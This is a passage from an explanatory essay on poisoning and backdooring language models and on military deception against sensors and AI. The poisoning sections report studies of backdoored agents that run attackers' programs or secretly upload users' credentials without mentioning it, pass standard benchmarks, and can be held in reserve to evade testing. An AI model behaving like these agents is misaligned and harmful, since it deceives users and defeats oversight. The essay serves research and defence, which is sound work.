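With a backdoor, the attacker can choose a trigger that honest writers never use. Every page that contains the trigger then supports the planted behaviour, however many other pages the collection has. This is a simplification, because training on unrelated text can also disturb what a model has learned, but it suggests why the number of poisoned documents could matter more than their share of the collection.

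### The 250-document result

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters.

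The larger models received more text, as they would in practice. The standard amount was about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. Some of the smaller models received half or double the standard amount. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data. Each contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

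The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing each token from 50 equally likely ones. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

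Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter one. If the attack had depended on that share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents. But in the graphs Anthropic published with its summary of the work, the smallest model responded later and less to the 250 documents than the other models did.

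The researchers found the same pattern when they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because a model needs several successive updates to learn the behaviour.

The number of poisoned examples, more than their share of the data, also mattered most in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80 percent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

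Later training on clean data weakened the backdoors, though not always quickly. When researchers kept training the model with the German backdoor on ordinary text, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. In fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the harmful-request backdoor's success rate to almost zero.

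The researchers also imitated safety training by teaching models to answer German questions in English. After 100 such examples, the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo worked less than 30 percent of the time, and similar training almost eliminated the backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. This test favoured the defender, who trained against the exact behaviour the attacker had planted, which a real developer would have to guess.

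Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted at the start of training survive realistic safety training, or whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned data. Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models. It also argues that the number of documents was never the attacker's main difficulty, since anyone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters.

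### Backdoors that act

Two experiments from 2026 planted behaviours that would be more useful to an attacker. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run an attacker's program on its user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands.

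One version of the backdoor used a rare string of characters as its trigger, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other used any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear on that company's computers without the attacker's help. The file-path version worked on 13.1 percent of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest. The rare string worked on only 10.5 percent, even in the largest model.

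These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the planted command at least once in 32 attempts. An average success rate of only 8 percent per attempt could produce the 92.7 percent figure, since 1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93. The user is still at risk, because the attacker needs only one success and an agent may encounter the trigger many times.

The backdoor hardly weakened during three stages of clean training. Poisoned documents that described the rule as a fact achieved the 92.7 percent, while those that demonstrated it in mock conversations achieved 3.2 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a habit of response but leaves a false belief about the world uncorrected. If so, a backdoor is not sharply distinct from a false belief, since the model acts on a false belief about what a particular situation calls for.

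*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) considered an attacker who fine-tunes a model and publishes it for others to download. The fine-tuned agents did what users asked, but once the date in their instructions reached 2026, they also uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker. They did so on at least 99.6 percent of requests, and in the main tests none of their replies mentioned it. The original model, shown the same upload, mentioned it more than 90 percent of the time. The replies in the training examples never mentioned the upload, and the agents learned to write similar ones without being rewarded for keeping quiet.

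The researchers varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 training runs. The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 percent of the data. Clean examples helped the attacker by making the backdoor harder to detect. In 31 of the 36 successful runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the agent uploaded credentials on no more than 2 percent of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, this was true of only 7 of 27 runs, and the other 20 would have been easy to catch.

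| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples and result |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | Gibberish after a trigger | 100 failed; 250 worked at every size |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switching to German | 50 to 90 gave over 80% success |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | Uploading credentials | None worked below 750; common from about 1,000 |
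| Hu and colleagues, training from scratch, rare trigger | Running an attacker's program | 2,500 gave 1.4% success; about 500,000 gave 20% in a comparable run |

The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor therefore varies greatly with the behaviour and the training method, and 250 is not a general constant. For a given backdoor, the number may stay about the same however much clean data surrounds the poisoned examples. Hu and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data. The evidence from models trained from scratch still only goes up to 13 billion parameters. Both sets of results suggest that larger models are no harder to poison, but applying this to the leading models is an extrapolation.

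### Getting planted text into the training data

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. An outsider would have to get it past the developer's selection process. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this by posting comments on web pages. They found comments on 3.4 percent of a sample of 181,857 pages. In simulations, 71.9 percent of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those then passed the developer's filters:

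0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. The attacker could automate the posting and save effort by skipping pages without comments. But the estimate relies on one set of publicly available filters, and other developers' filters may let through much more or much less.

The same researchers then tested whether such comments would change a model's opinions. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. When the planted text made up 0.1 percent of the data, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. Further training on clean instruction-following data shrank this difference from 19 percentage points to less than 3, though the smallest model kept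 about 40 percent of the effect.

Planted preferences faded more in larger models, but the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted worked better in larger models. The two studies used different models, training data and measures of success, so the comparison is loose. Still, we would expect this difference if ordinary training data contain plenty of other evidence about car makers but almost nothing that would make a model unlearn a rare trigger.

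### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt outside the laboratory to plant material for language models is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) counts 150 sites, which republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder reports that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, suggested that the network's real audience was chatbots, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM is short for large language model).

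The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33 percent of their answers. The audit doesn't show that any model had learned the stories in training, though it became the standard evidence that Russia had poisoned Western AI. Meduza reported the audit under the headline *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), but the article quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data".

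A chatbot with web search can repeat a false story that its model never saw in training if the search adds a Pravda page to the input. The operator can fix this by blocking the site, but that won't help if the model learned the story in training. Asking the same question with search switched off would help show where the story came from.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a rival audit, in which researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions in April 2025, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, only 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites, often while warning that the claims were unverified. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

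The researchers concluded that chatbots repeat claims from such sites mainly where there is a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have written little. All 34 references to Pravda came in answers to narrow questions, either NewsGuard's or ones they had matched to specific Pravda stories. None came in answers to the three questions about well-known falsehoods that the mainstream press had already debunked.

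This is good evidence about when chatbots cite the network, but weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation. The researchers reasoned that successful grooming would produce references to Pravda on all sorts of subjects. But flooding the web works best where few honest pages compete, so grooming would also succeed mainly in data voids. The two explanations are therefore compatible. Lawfare describes how a false story can fill such a void after fringe outlets have repeated it often enough.

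A later audit gives the data-void explanation mixed support. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) examined chatbots' use of Russian state media for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. According to Riddle, an online publication, it also attributed the problem to information voids. It found that the language of the question mattered little but the subject mattered a great deal. Questions about NATO or peace talks produced far more links to pro-Kremlin sources than questions about Ukrainian refugees. Reliable sources have written a vast amount about NATO, so a shortage of them can't be the whole explanation.

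These audits mostly measured what chatbots found when they searched. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked at training data instead. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers take training text. By November 2025 the archive contained about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from these pages, because the training data for the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023, before most of them existed.

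It did find that the model, when given the opening sentence of a 2023 article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, could complete the article almost word for word. The article made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the archive had copied it at least 17 times. So state propaganda has entered a large model's training data. But a model that can recite an article doesn't necessarily repeat its claims when someone asks about the laboratories.

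Pages that got into the archive did not necessarily get into the model either. The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of the site's articles. A Chinese operation called Glassbridge built pages that load their text with a script, which the archive's crawler doesn't run, so it saved empty pages.

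DFRLab nevertheless concludes that Pravda's pages will "almost certainly" skew future models, and cites the 250-document result in support. The comparison is misleading, even though forty thousand pages is 160 times as many, because the 250 documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger that had no other meaning, while Pravda's claims about Ukraine compete with everything else written about the war. DFRLab also writes that only complete retraining can remove such material, but clean training weakened planted behaviour in several of the experiments above. There is solid evidence that the network has influenced some chatbots' answers through search, but it is still unknown whether it has changed what any model has learned in training.

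### Backdoors held in reserve

A deceiver who has a working backdoor must also decide when to use it. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied this problem for resources such as double agents, broken codes and new weapons. Using such a resource to surprise an opponent may reveal it, so its owner has to choose between risking it now and keeping it "for a potentially more important event later". The British had faced this choice with their double agents, whose greatest value came from the deception for the Normandy landings.

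A small example shows how strong the case for waiting can be. Suppose the stakes are worth 1 in 95 percent of months and 100 in the other 5 percent. Using the asset wins that month's stakes but exposes it, and an unused asset has a 95 percent chance of surviving until the next month. If the owner waits for a month with high stakes, the asset's value V satisfies

V = 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0.95 × V

so V is about 51. Using the asset in an ordinary month would win 1 and sacrifice a future worth 0.95 × 51, or about 49. Waiting is still the better choice unless the asset's chance of surviving each month falls below 17 percent.

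The target sees many months in a row in which nothing goes wrong. Axelrod suggests that leaders may become overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes get large. This example shows one way that could happen, because the target's good record comes from months in which the deceiver had good reason to wait.

Tests of an AI model can mislead in the same way. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a backdoor. If the model would pass an ordinary test with or without one, passing should leave the estimate at 10 percent. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5 percent on standard tests after their initial training, against 58.3 percent for a clean one. Without the trigger, the finished agents issued the planted command in at most 0.06 percent of samples. Even at the highest rate, 1,000 trigger-free trials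 in which the command never appeared would lower the developer's estimate only from 10 percent to about 6. Pallakonda and colleagues found that 18 standard benchmarks, including safety tests, could not distinguish their poisoned models from clean ones.

The comparison with a double agent has limits. A double agent can choose when to deceive, but an attacker can hold a backdoor in reserve only by controlling its trigger. A backdoor triggered by a date or a common file path will activate whenever that condition occurs, even if the stakes are low. Developers also replace their models often, which limits how long a backdoor remains usable. And a single use might not expose the backdoor, because the victim could mistake the result for an ordinary model failure, so an attacker who expects that mistake has less reason to wait.

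A defender can check each action before it happens instead of relying on past behaviour. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that examines every command an agent issues. It caught all the planted uploads and wrongly flagged 1.73 percent of legitimate commands. But every planted upload used the same command, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would handle an unfamiliar attack.

### Poisoning an adversary's AI

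Governments may also want to use data poisoning. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that the United States should covertly poison the military AI of adversaries such as China and Russia. An enemy drone might then fail to recognise American vehicles. Conti would allow such operations in peacetime and conduct them under the law on covert action, which requires the president's approval and notice to Congress.

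Conti thinks the surest method would be to recruit an engineer who works on the adversary's system, though it is also the hardest and riskiest. The attack would take little effort compared with guarding against it. It could also help the attacker without causing any wrong identifications, because commanders who suspected their AI might go back to slower human methods.

Conti concedes that the proposal carries several dangers. Adversaries could retaliate, and the United States is particularly exposed because its forces rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data. If a poisoned system killed civilians, its owner could blame Washington. Such operations could also erode trust in AI around the world, but Conti considers protecting American forces more important.

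An episode from the First World War suggests that a deception can also mislead the deceiver's own side. In the usual account, British naval intelligence fed Germany false evidence in 1916 that Britain was about to land troops on the Belgian coast, and Germany moved forces there in response. British officers who didn't know about the ruse then saw the German troops gathering and feared an invasion of England.

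Some of the alarm that year had a different cause. *The invasion of England* (Sutherland, 2016), a passage from the memoirs of a doctor serving with the Royal Marines in Kent, describes troops manning trenches through a stormy night to await a German landing. Three elderly volunteers died of pneumonia afterwards. Sutherland blames the alarm on a War Office warning about enemy spies in British uniform, from which someone had dropped the word "spies". The memoir doesn't mention the ruse, so any link between the two stories is a guess. They may concern different alarms, or the ruse may have made the army readier to believe a garbled message.

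The danger doesn't depend on the details of 1916, though. If the United States poisoned a rival's reconnaissance model, the model might mistake an American exercise for an attack, and the rival might mobilise in response. American analysts would see a real mobilisation, and few of them would know that their own government had caused it.

A supporter of Conti's plan could reply that the ruse worked, since the Germans did move their troops. They could add that the scare arose because one part of the British government had not told another about the ruse, and that better coordination would have prevented it. An insider could also confine the poisoned data to one military system and keep it out of the public data from which American models learn. A narrow trigger could let the system work normally except when it detected American equipment.

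Using insiders would make the plan safer than flooding the web. Coordination is harder to guarantee, because covert action depends on few people knowing about it. In Sutherland's account, the War Office didn't at first realise that it had caused the alarm, even though the original warning was not a deception. The narrow trigger is the most doubtful part of the reply. When Pallakonda and colleagues trained a model four times on the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples, changing only the random seed, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent, and the training error did not reflect the difference. They could measure the success rate because they had the finished models, but an attacker who had poisoned a foreign army's data would probably not have that army's model to test.

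## Decoys, camouflage and altered surroundings

An attacker who can't reach a foreign army's model or training data can still change what is in front of the army's sensors. NCAP's *Camouflage, Concealment and Deception* distinguishes decoys from camouflage and concealment. Camouflage makes an object blend into its surroundings, concealment covers it up, and a decoy is a dummy that draws the enemy's attention away from the real object.

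A decoy only has to reproduce the signals the target uses to classify an object and cost less than the object. Painted wood is enough to fool a daylight camera, but a decoy needs a heater to fool a thermal camera and metal to fool a radar, so each new kind of sensor raises its price.

Suppose an army has 10 rocket launchers and adds 30 dummies that the enemy can't tell from real ones. The enemy has to fire at all 40 to be sure of destroying the 10, and three-quarters of its missiles hit dummies. The dummies only have to be convincing until the enemy fires.

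A decoy's effectiveness also depends on its location. *German Decoy Targets*, an article in the wartime American bulletin Tactical and Technical Trends, describes a decoy 20 miles from a large industrial town that drew most of an attack meant for the town. The article found decoys less useful near coasts, where crews could locate the real target more easily, but five decoys around one seaport still diverted over a third of a large bomber force.

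### Metal strips over Hamburg

On the night of 24 July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped millions of strips of metal-backed paper, code-named WINDOW. A metal strip reflects radio waves most strongly when it is about half a wavelength long. The German Würzburg radar, which directed guns and fighters, used a wavelength of about 53 centimetres, so the British cut the strips to about 27 centimetres.

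A strip of that length, tumbling at random, reflects on average as much as a target with an area of about 0.15 × wavelength², or 0.04 square metres. A bundle of 2,000 well-separated strips therefore reflects as much as a target of about 84 square metres, roughly the same as a heavy bomber. Each aircraft dropped about one bundle a minute, so German operators saw radar echoes that looked like a large number of bombers.

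The British lost 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5 percent, compared with about 6 percent in earlier attacks on Hamburg. But the strips worked only on radars near the right wavelength. Searchlight crews could still see the bombers, and the Germans quickly sent up fighters whose pilots hunted by eye over the burning city. In the next three large raids on Hamburg, the last on 2 August, British losses rose to 2.2, 3.6 and 4.1 percent, although a thunderstorm contributed to the last figure. The Germans later gave their night fighters a radar with a much longer wavelength, which the existing strips barely affected.

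The British had hesitated to use WINDOW because they feared the Germans would copy it. In a 1947 lecture, reprinted as the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*, R. V. Jones recalled learning in December 1942 that the Germans already knew about it and were afraid to use it themselves in case the British copied it.

WINDOW worked again on D-Day, when aircraft dropped it in a pattern that imitated a convoy. Allied aircraft had already attacked the German coastal radars so heavily that barely more than 10 percent could operate. Jones said the false landing east of the Seine easily fooled the operators of those that remained. With so few radars working, the Germans had little to compare the false convoy with.

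### Counting wrecks in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days to drive them out of Kosovo. Most of its pilots flew above 15,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and from that height a log on a pair of old truck wheels could pass for a gun. Yugoslav troops also built a fake missile launcher out of the material used for milk cartons, and stretched plastic sheeting across a river to imitate a bridge.

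NATO's successive counts of what it had hit differ enormously:

| Source of the figure | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Guns and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, as the bombing ended in June 1999 | about 120 | about 220 | up to 450 |
| NATO's review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| US Air Force investigators, as *Newsweek* reported in May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

*Newsweek* accused the Air Force of burying the last set of figures. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, and the Air Force defended the September review, which had combined pilots' reports with cockpit video, satellite images and other evidence. The lowest figures came from a ground search for wrecks, and the Yugoslav army could have towed damaged vehicles away before the investigators came. Yugoslav officers said they had lost 13 tanks, which is close to the wreck count, but they had an obvious motive to play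 down their losses.

The gap also includes misses, vehicles that several pilots each claimed, and damaged vehicles that the army recovered, so it is not a clean measure of how well the decoys worked, though people often cite it as one. The case does show how little the attacker knew at the time. A pilot who destroys a good dummy sees an explosion and reports a tank, so the deception also corrupts the attacker's records. If a developer trained a recognition model on those strike reports, some of the pictures labelled "tank" would show logs and plastic, even if nobody had broken into the database.

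### Decoys in Ukraine

In the summer of 2022, Ukraine put out wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher that Russia badly wanted to destroy. Russian drones spotted the copies and passed their positions to ships armed with cruise missiles, according to a *Washington Post* report reprinted in the Press Herald. The copies could be indistinguishable from real launchers through a drone's camera. The Russians fired at least ten Kalibr missiles at them in the first few weeks. Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion* (2024) gives the price of a Kalibr as $6.5 million, so ten cost $65 million.

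As in Kosovo, the attacker overstated its successes. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) quotes an American diplomat as saying that Russia had claimed to have destroyed more HIMARS than the United States had sent. Russia may have been lying rather than fooled by decoys. The missile count came from Ukrainian officials, who benefit from the story, and Ukraine's General Staff has declined to discuss decoys.

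Metinvest, a Ukrainian steel company, makes replica howitzers and radars, and judges them by how soon the Russians destroy them. CNN reported that hundreds had been destroyed, according to Ukrinform's *Russia destroyed hundreds of Ukrainian decoy weapons*. A decoy can help even if the enemy suspects it is fake. A maker of inflatable tanks told UNITED24 Media, in *How this 100 year old war trick is outsmarting Russian drones*, that doubt slows the drone operator's decision, particularly if the owner keeps moving the dummies as a real unit would.

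Russia sends cheap unarmed decoy drones, mostly of a type called Gerbera, alongside its armed Shahed-type drones. In December 2025, it launched an average of 166 drones a night. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, used Ukrainian Air Force reports to estimate that 38 percent of these were decoys, and put the interception rate at 81 percent.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* gives that month's hit rate as 17.27 percent for all drones and 28.21 percent for armed ones. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that 61 percent of the drones were armed and about 39 percent were decoys. The two estimates agree closely, but both probably rest on the same Air Force reports, so the second does little to confirm the first.

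Together the figures suggest that the interception rate overstates how well the defences stopped armed drones. Russia launched about 5,150 drones that month, of which about 3,190 were armed. If 28.21 percent of the armed drones hit, that makes about 900 hits. Only 987 drones got past the defences in total, so nearly all of those must have been armed, and the defences stopped only about 70 percent of the armed drones. The other 1,950 or so drones were decoys, and almost all of them count as interceptions. The figures don't show how many decoys Ukraine used a missile on and how many it jammed or brought down more cheaply.

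Ukraine now does the same to Russia. *Ukraine Deploys "100s" of Decoys With Long Range Strikes, Confusing Russians* (Low, 2026) relays a *Kyiv Post* report that Ukraine sends hundreds of decoys with its long-range strikes, and that Russian batteries reveal their positions by firing at them. The account is partisan and gives no count of wasted missiles, but the method is plausible because the Blue Force gave away its firing points in the same way in the Chinese exercise at Zhurihe.

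Drone operators, pilots and radar crews misjudged most of the decoys, and the public figures don't separate their mistakes from those of software, so none of these cases isolates the effect of deception on AI.

### What a machine notices

A decoy maker can check whether a decoy would fool a person by looking at it. This doesn't work for a recognition program, which may rely on details that people ignore. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They changed photographs so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a trained model give each one a different label, which they had chosen at random. They then filed each photograph under its new label, which would look wrong to a person.

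A new model trained only on this collection nevertheless identified 63 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten categories. The faint patterns added to the collection must therefore carry real information about what cats and lorries look like, even though people don't use it. These patterns help a model classify unaltered pictures, so relying on them isn't a malfunction. But an opponent can paint them onto something else, and an inflatable tank good enough to fool people might not fool a model that relies on patterns found in real armour.

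Models can also miss what a person sees at once. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, tells a story in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) about Marines who spent six days helping engineers train a DARPA system to detect approaching people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all of them succeeded. Some somersaulted for 300 metres, one dressed up as a fir tree, and two hid under a cardboard box, where a human sentry would have noticed them giggling. The engineers had trained the system on people walking, not somersaulting. This is an anecdote about one early system, and a few more days of training might have fixed that particular failure.

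### Altered objects in physical tests

A pattern that fools a model as a digital file has to survive much more in the open, including printing, changing light, distance and the angle of the camera. Researchers allow for this by searching for a pattern that works on average over many simulated conditions:

choose the pattern that maximises the average, over angles, distances and lighting, of the model's score for the wrong label

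Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues used this method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) to colour a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, a standard model classified it as a rifle 82 times and as a turtle twice. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their model classified it as a speed limit sign in every photograph taken under controlled conditions and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car.

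In both tests the model only had to name an object that filled much of the picture. A detector, which also has to find the object in a wider scene, is harder to fool. *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, describes a printed shirt meant to hide its wearer from YOLOv2, a detector that was already a few years old. The pattern succeeded 74 percent of the time when the researchers added it to images digitally, and 57 percent when somebody wore it. In all three studies, the researchers had access to the model and could refine the pattern against it.

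Commercial products do better still. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of production cars. One attack could defeat a particular function of one car every time, but most attacks failed on most cars. The researchers traced much of the difference to the systems' memory, which keeps a detected sign on the display until the car has passed it.

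Hiding an object is much harder when the system remembers earlier detections. Suppose a pattern hides a sign in 90 percent of frames, and the car records 20 frames as it approaches. If the frames were independent, the system would have a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of missing the sign in all 20. A false sign that appears in only 10 percent of frames would have an 88 percent chance of registering at least once. Successive frames are far from independent, so the real gap is smaller. Still, a military system that remembers every detection would be easier to fool with a decoy than with camouflage, and one that waits for several detections in a row would be harder to fool with either.

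### False positions

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position by timing signals from at least four satellites. The signals travel about 300 metres per microsecond, so a small timing error causes a large position error. In spoofing, an attacker can make a receiver track imitation signals by transmitting them slightly more strongly than the faint real ones. The attacker delays each signal by a different amount to match what a receiver at the false position would pick up, because delaying them all equally would only make the receiver's clock wrong. Jamming, which drowns the signals in noise, is a form of denial, and the receiver can usually detect the loss.

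Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin sent false GPS signals to a small unmanned helicopter at White Sands, New Mexico, in June 2012, while it hovered several hundred metres from their transmitter. The signals indicated that the helicopter was climbing, so its autopilot made it descend, and a safety pilot had to take over before it hit the ground. The owner had agreed to the test. The helicopter used civilian signals, which had no protection against imitation, whereas military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to fake.

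A drone can check its satellite position against its own motion sensors, but a patient attacker can exploit the sensors' drift. An accelerometer that is wrong by 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × 100² = 50 metres after 100 seconds. A false signal that moves the drone by less than 50 metres in that time looks like ordinary sensor error. Raising the noise at a listening station by a few percent a day works the same way.

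Ukraine has produced many field results, but they are hard to interpret. On the night of 25 November 2024, Ukraine's air force counted 188 Russian drones and said it had shot down 76. About 95 others disappeared from radar or came down because of electronic interference. The 95 or so include drones lost to spoofing and to jamming, and probably decoys that ran out of fuel.

Spoofing satellite signals doesn't depend on AI, since it also works on an ordinary autopilot with no learned parts. AI may even reduce the danger, because a drone that recognises the landscape below it can navigate without satellites. But an opponent can then try to alter the landscape or how it appears to the camera.

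### From the laboratory to the field

The physical tests above differ from a battlefield in ways that mostly favour the attacker. The researchers knew the model, chose the camera and the weather, and could try again. Defenders' tests also have limits. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) argues that tests under normal conditions provide no evidence of how a system will behave once an adversary is present, and lists jamming, spoofing and sensor denial as future work. *RedPhys* (2026), a platform for attacking models that guide robots and vehicles, addresses a similar gap, since most existing tests of this kind look for harmful text rather than a misjudged scene.

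DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme to find out what happens outside the laboratory. Its *SABER* page says that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The programme is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years.

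Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that earlier work had focused too much on the model, and that an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. The plan is to spend nine months on ground vehicles, with four exercises, and then repeat the process with drones. The ground vehicles carry colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, while the drones carry colour and thermal cameras. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells bidders to consider the effects on several sensors, and says that the agency will vary how much the attackers know about the system.

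That design would answer the two main objections to the laboratory results, but DARPA does not appear to have published any findings yet. The public record consists of plans and contracts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million award in February 2026, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million award in May. The Pentagon will have good reason to keep the results secret if they are bad, so outsiders could infer very little from continued silence.

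### Whether sensors end deception

Many officers and scholars think that cheap drones, commercial satellites and AI are making the battlefield transparent. *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, makes a strong version of this case, arguing that better sensors and faster data processing are making even hidden nuclear forces easier to find. More sensors mean more signals for a decoy to imitate. A dummy with an 80 percent chance of fooling each of four independent sensors has only a 41 percent chance of fooling all four (0.8⁴). Frequent images also make it harder to put a dummy in place unobserved.

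Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue in *Military Deception* that technologies of misdirection are winning, although American planners had hoped for decades that technology would give them an all-knowing view of the battlefield. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist develops the idea of "fog-of-war machines", automated systems that generate confusion faster than an enemy can clear it up.

Requiring a target to pass all four sensors' tests also helps the launchers' owner, because real launchers sometimes fail. If a real launcher has an independent 90 percent chance of passing each test, an attacker who insists on all four will ignore about a third of the real launchers (1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34). The owner can increase that share at very little cost by making real launchers look slightly fake.

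Ryan and Singer, who made several research visits to Ukraine, write in *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) that precision weapons guided by military and commercial sensors have made deception harder. But they open with an example of it succeeding. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recorded Ukrainian voices, then attacked elsewhere, near Lyptsi, with ground robots and drones. Four months earlier, Ukraine had surprised Russia with an offensive into the Kursk region, across one of the most closely watched borders in the world.

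Sensors are increasingly good at detecting that something is there but worse at identifying it, and even an image of a real brigade can't show what its commander intends. This distinction resolves part of the disagreement. Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, two US Army officers writing for the Modern War Institute, point to the Battle of Cannae in 216 BC, where the Romans could see nearly all of Hannibal's army and still walked into his trap. Askew and Salinas expect deceivers to give up hiding and concentrate on influencing how the enemy, including its AI, interprets what it sees.

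The transparency case looks stronger against cheap dummies that sit in one place for weeks, while Geist and Blumenthal's looks stronger in a fight that lasts minutes. A Gerbera drone, for example, has to pass for an armed one only until somebody fires at it. Commanders buy AI partly to act faster, which leaves less time for checking, and this may help deceivers more than better recognition hurts them.

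### What decoys reveal

Decoys can also give information away. The Germans numbered their V-2 rocket sites, including the dummies, and the British used the numbered dummy sites to estimate that Germany planned to fire 800 rockets a month. The intended figure was 900.

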